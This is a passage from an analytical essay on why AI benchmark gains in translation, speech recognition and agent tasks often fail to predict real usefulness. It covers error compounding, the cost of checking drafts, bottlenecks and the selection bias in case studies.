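times faster. With 60% of the work done ten times faster, research goes 2.2 times faster. Making that 60% infinitely fast raises the figure only to 2.5. Raising the share to 90%, still at ten times the speed, gives 5.3. Large gains therefore depend on AI taking over the remaining tasks, more than on its getting faster at the ones it already does.

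Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over those tasks soon, including the choice of what to study. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier agents produced in open-ended research. METR's failed attempt to get useful new tests out of the models also suggests such a gap. But these results are for particular models, and later ones may do better, given that agents were failing at nearly every freelance project a year ago.

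The argument that slow institutions delay the use of AI is weaker for AI companies, which can change their own procedures in a week. An early date for automated research could therefore be right even if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, though experiments would still need chips and time to run. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That forecast is about ability, and none of their methods estimates how long employers would take to use it.

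## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the cases, scores rose well before users benefited much. The main exception is eBay's translation system, where a small rise in BLEU came with a large rise in exports. The last column below is a judgement, because nobody knows how much exports should increase with a four-point rise in BLEU.

| Case | Change in score | Change in usefulness | Delay | Who bears errors | What else was needed | The score's error |
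| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eBay, 2014 | About 4 BLEU points | Exports up 11–17% | A few months | Shopper, who can see a photo | Nothing at first, later more listings | Understated |
| Post-editing experiment, 2024 | Ten times the training compute (in place of a score) | 12% less working time | None | Translator, then client | A skilled checker | Small |
| Routine freelance translation, 2016–17 | 60% fewer errors on simple sentences | Human translators' sales down 13–20% | Almost none | Client | Nothing | Small |
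| US translator employment | Same | Headcount rose until 2019, then fell | 2–9 years | Hospitals, courts, firms | Someone to take responsibility | Overstated |
| Customer-service calls | Switchboard errors down from 14% to about 5% | A sixth to a fifth of words still wrong in 2020 | 4 years or more | Caller and company | Training on varied speech | Overstated |
| Voice assistants | Same | Wide use, mostly for simple requests | Until 2025 for harder requests | User, who can repeat the request | Better interpretation, links to services | Overstated |
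| Medical notes | Good enough to draft notes | From almost nothing to 2 minutes saved per patient, less burnout | Weeks | Patient | Checking by the clinician | Overstated time saved, missed burnout |
| Programming agents, 2025 | Time horizon of about an hour | Experienced developers 19% slower | About a year | Developer and project maintainers | Knowledge of the project | Overstated at first |

Users tended to benefit quickly when they could ignore errors and needed nothing new. Medical notes only partly fit this pattern, because hospitals adopted the software quickly even though patients bear the consequences of its mistakes. Much of the remaining difference between the cases is arithmetical.

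### Length and reliability

The arithmetic for a phone agent with ten details to get right also applies to text. With independent errors at a rate of e per word, the chance that a passage of n words contains none is

(1 − e)^n

| Error rate per word | 20 words | 100 words | 500 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Suppose a speech recogniser's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and later to 0.1%. Someone who dictates 20-word messages gets most of the benefit by the time the rate reaches 1%. Someone who needs flawless 500-word letters gets almost no benefit at that rate, because under 1% of the letters are error-free, but that share rises to 61% when the error rate reaches 0.1%. The two users would give very different dates for when the same software became useful.

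Few people need a perfect transcript, so e should be the rate of errors that matter. If only one wrong word in ten matters, a WER of 1% gives an e of 0.1%, and 61% of the letters are good enough.

Real errors also cluster. Suppose nine speakers in ten have an error rate of 0.1% and the tenth has 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but about 55% of 500-word transcripts are clean, rather than under 1%, and almost none of the clean ones are the tenth speaker's. Clustering therefore makes a product useful to most people sooner than the average error rate suggests, but leaves a minority with a product that doesn't work, as happened with accents.

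*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a similar model for AI agents, with task length measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in words. If the failure rate per minute is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

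This model also implies that an agent's 50% time horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. METR originally found a ratio of 4 to 6 (Kwa et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*), so agents failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would imply.

The likely reason is that failures cluster by task, as GPT-5's did. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that when METR ran an agent several times on one task, every run had the same outcome in 83% of cases. Independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. Zhao also proves that a time-horizon curve alone isn't enough to distinguish this clustering from a failure rate that falls as a task goes on.

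In experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and found that accuracy fell even on the early steps that both versions of the task shared. Longer lists in the instructions were the largest single cause. For tasks like these, e rises with n, so the formula overestimates performance on long tasks.

### The cost of checking

The rule for when post-editing pays also works for time. A tool helps only if

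time to get a draft + time to check it + (chance it fails × time to fix it) < time to do the work unaided

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied this rule to their test of office tasks. Experts said the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a draft took 109. If the expert starts again whenever a draft isn't good enough, and the model needs up to five minutes to write it, the draft must be good enough at least

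(5 + 109) / 404 ≈ 28%

of the time. The researchers counted a draft as good enough only if a grader preferred it to a professional's version.

| Model | Drafts good enough | Speed compared with an expert alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

An expert who tried GPT-4o first would have lost time, so it made sense not to use it. Improvements up to about 28% did not help that expert, and each percentage point above that saved four minutes a task. The true threshold is probably lower, because experts can repair a draft instead of starting again. When graders preferred the human's version to GPT-5's, they most often called GPT-5's acceptable but weaker.

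A bigger jump comes when drafts are reliable enough that nobody needs to check them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) points out that as long as an expert reviews every draft, GPT-5 can make the work at most about 3.6 times faster (404 / 113.5), even if every draft is perfect. Without the review, the work would be 90 times faster.

Lijo tested when an AI reviewer would stop checking financial briefs that another model had drafted. The reviewer's instructions said that a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error would lose 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the stated error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% it did so in all of them. This shows how a small change in quality can remove a whole stage of the work,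 but it is weak evidence about people because the reviewer was a single model doing arithmetic from its instructions.

People may take much longer to stop checking drafts, because they need evidence that stopping is safe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drafts contain an error, someone must check about 300 in a row and find no errors. To show the same for 0.1%, they must check about 3,000.

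People can also stop too early. Lijo re-analyses an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model did it badly. One group took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for consultants without AI, but its share of correct answers was 60.0% instead of 84.5%. The AI saved time overall only if someone could put a wrong answer right later in less than

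11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

A study that timed only the consultants would have recorded a saving of 30%.

Transcription has a checking threshold too. Gaur and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency*, found that correcting a machine's transcript was worse than typing from scratch unless its WER was under 30%. Other results vary a good deal:

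- *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) found that correcting machine transcripts did worse than the fully manual process.
- The team behind *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) found that starting from a machine transcript could halve the time.
- Transcribers in *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (2022) coped well with a WER of 36%, perhaps because they already knew the speaker's voice.

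According to *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), recognisers can now reliably achieve error rates below 30%. But the average error rate can be below that threshold while the rate for some users is still above it, as it was for many of the Black speakers in the 2020 test of five leading systems.

Length and checking can therefore both keep usefulness flat for years and then make it jump, even though the score rises smoothly. For total usefulness across all users to jump, many users must have similar thresholds. Suppose a thousand firms will each adopt a tool once its success rate is high enough. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 10% to 60%, each percentage point of improvement adds 20 firms. But if all the thresholds lie between 27% and 29%, all thousand firms adopt the tool as its success rate rises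 from 27% to 29%.

### Bottlenecks

The earlier formula for the speed-up of AI research, 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k), applies to any job in which a tool makes a share s of the work k times faster. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* gives an example from a language-revival project, where transcribers worked on a 30-minute recording that mixed English with another language. By hand, they needed 85.5 minutes to find the stretches in each language and 91.5 minutes to transcribe the English. Correcting a recogniser's draft instead cut the transcription time to 59.3 minutes.

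Transcription was 52% of the work and became 1.54 times faster, so the formula gives

1 / (0.48 + 0.52 / 1.54) ≈ 1.22

The measured figure was 1.25, because the software also made finding the speech slightly quicker. Even a perfect, instant transcript would have made the whole job only about 2.1 times faster. WER could therefore keep improving for years and these transcribers would hardly notice.

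Checking can also be the bottleneck. When Saon and colleagues measured human accuracy, an hour of telephone speech took 12 to 14 hours to transcribe carefully and about two more to check. If a machine's transcript takes as long to check as a careful person's, even a perfect recogniser would make the whole job only about seven times faster.

Bottlenecks make usefulness level off instead of jump, but they also change the value of other improvements. In the language-revival project, halving the time needed to find the speech would have made the manual job about a third faster. If transcription were instant, the same improvement would have made the job twice as fast. An advance can therefore seem nearly worthless until something else improves. This probably happened with accurate speech recognition in voice assistants.

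### What a point is worth

The value of a one-point fall in WER depends on the starting error rate and the task. For 20-word messages, a fall from 11% to 10% raises the share transcribed without errors from 10% to 12%, while a fall from 2% to 1% raises it from 67% to 82%. For some tasks, even a large change may matter little. In *Automatic human utility evaluation of ASR systems*, Favre, Cheung and colleagues (2013) asked people to find the decisions in meeting transcripts with a range of error rates. WER correlated very poorly with people's success.

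The time post-editors save with each extra BLEU point also depends on which systems are compared. An earlier experiment with phrase-based systems found that each point saved 0.16 seconds a word. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with 13 neural systems and 15 professional post-editors working from English into Czech. An extra point added 0.04 seconds a word across all the systems, but saved 0.51 seconds a word among the best eight.

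Editors spent 4.1 seconds per word correcting the output of a translation system with a BLEU score of 36.4, and 6.5 seconds per word correcting the output of one with a score of 37.4. Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word. Much of the difference between the systems is probably noise, because each translated only 99 short passages and different editors corrected them. Still, a company choosing between the two by BLEU would have picked the one whose output took longer to edit.

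Score differences on one metric can be partly converted into differences on another. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) found, on one large set of comparisons, that a lead of 0.56 points on a version of COMET was as trustworthy as a lead of 2.34 BLEU points, meaning that human raters would agree equally often about which system is better. This doesn't show how much better the system is or what the difference is worth to anyone.

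The choice of units also determines the shape of a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 AI models on one scale. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, in a roughly straight line. The researchers acknowledge that a score like GPT-5's 2.6 means little by itself, so they also converted the scores into METR's time horizons, which the scores predict fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit).

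In that conversion, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so progress that is a straight line in those units is a steep exponential in time horizon. A time horizon is easier to interpret because hours of human work mean something outside the test, but neither curve's shape is evidence of how quickly usefulness grew.

### When a score did predict usefulness

Five conditions made a score a better guide, although each has an exception.

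- The test resembled the use. Each system's error rate on CallHome was within a point of its error rate on real customer-service calls. GDPval also resembles real work, yet models matched professionals on it with little visible effect on the economy.
- The difference in quality was large. Google's neural systems made far fewer errors than the old ones, and human translators' routine freelance sales fell almost at once. But the systems in the Czech experiment differed by as much as 12 BLEU points, nearly three times eBay's gain, and BLEU still failed to predict editing time.
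- Users could cheaply notice or ignore errors. This was true of eBay's shoppers. It is much less true of medical notes, which clinicians adopted anyway, perhaps because they valued the relief from writing them so highly.
- Nothing else had to change. The translators in Merali's experiment could use a better model immediately, and ten times the compute raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Amazon's shops had everything in place too, but better query translation raised sales a lot for some language pairs and hardly at all for others.
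- The alternative was poor. This helps explain why Amazon's results varied between language pairs. Freelance translation is the exception here. Clients could already hire competent translators, and many switched to the machine because it was free.

Most of these are facts about users and their work, so a forecaster can't learn them from a chart of scores. But a company can check some of them in advance, as Amazon's researchers did with search quality.

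### Whether the cases are a fair sample

Researchers like to write about surprises, so any collection of cases like these probably contains too many in which the score misled people. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 deployments in which benchmark results and real usefulness diverged. In one, a hospital system for predicting sepsis missed 67% of cases after doing well in its developer's tests. The collection is good evidence that similar failures occur in medicine, education, law and software, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody counted the deployments that went as expected.

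The table at the start of this section has the same weakness. The score overstated usefulness in five of its eight rows, but that fraction is not a reliable estimate for all deployments. There is also some selection in the other direction, because eBay and other companies chose which data to share.

The objection is weaker against the four mechanisms. The formulas hold however the examples were chosen, and several of the studies did not depend on a surprising result. Zouhar and colleagues were following up an experiment in which BLEU *had* predicted editing time, and Merali's randomised experiment found the benefit one would expect from better models.

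Lijo's review of published experiments, which provides a rough check on the overall pattern, lists nine results on how AI affected both the time people took and the quality of their work. In four, people worked faster with no loss of quality. In most of the others, they lost time, quality or both. This is a small sample of well-known studies, and few of them recorded how the model's benchmark scores had changed. To estimate reliably how often scores mislead, researchers would need to choose a set of deployments before anyone knew the outcomes.
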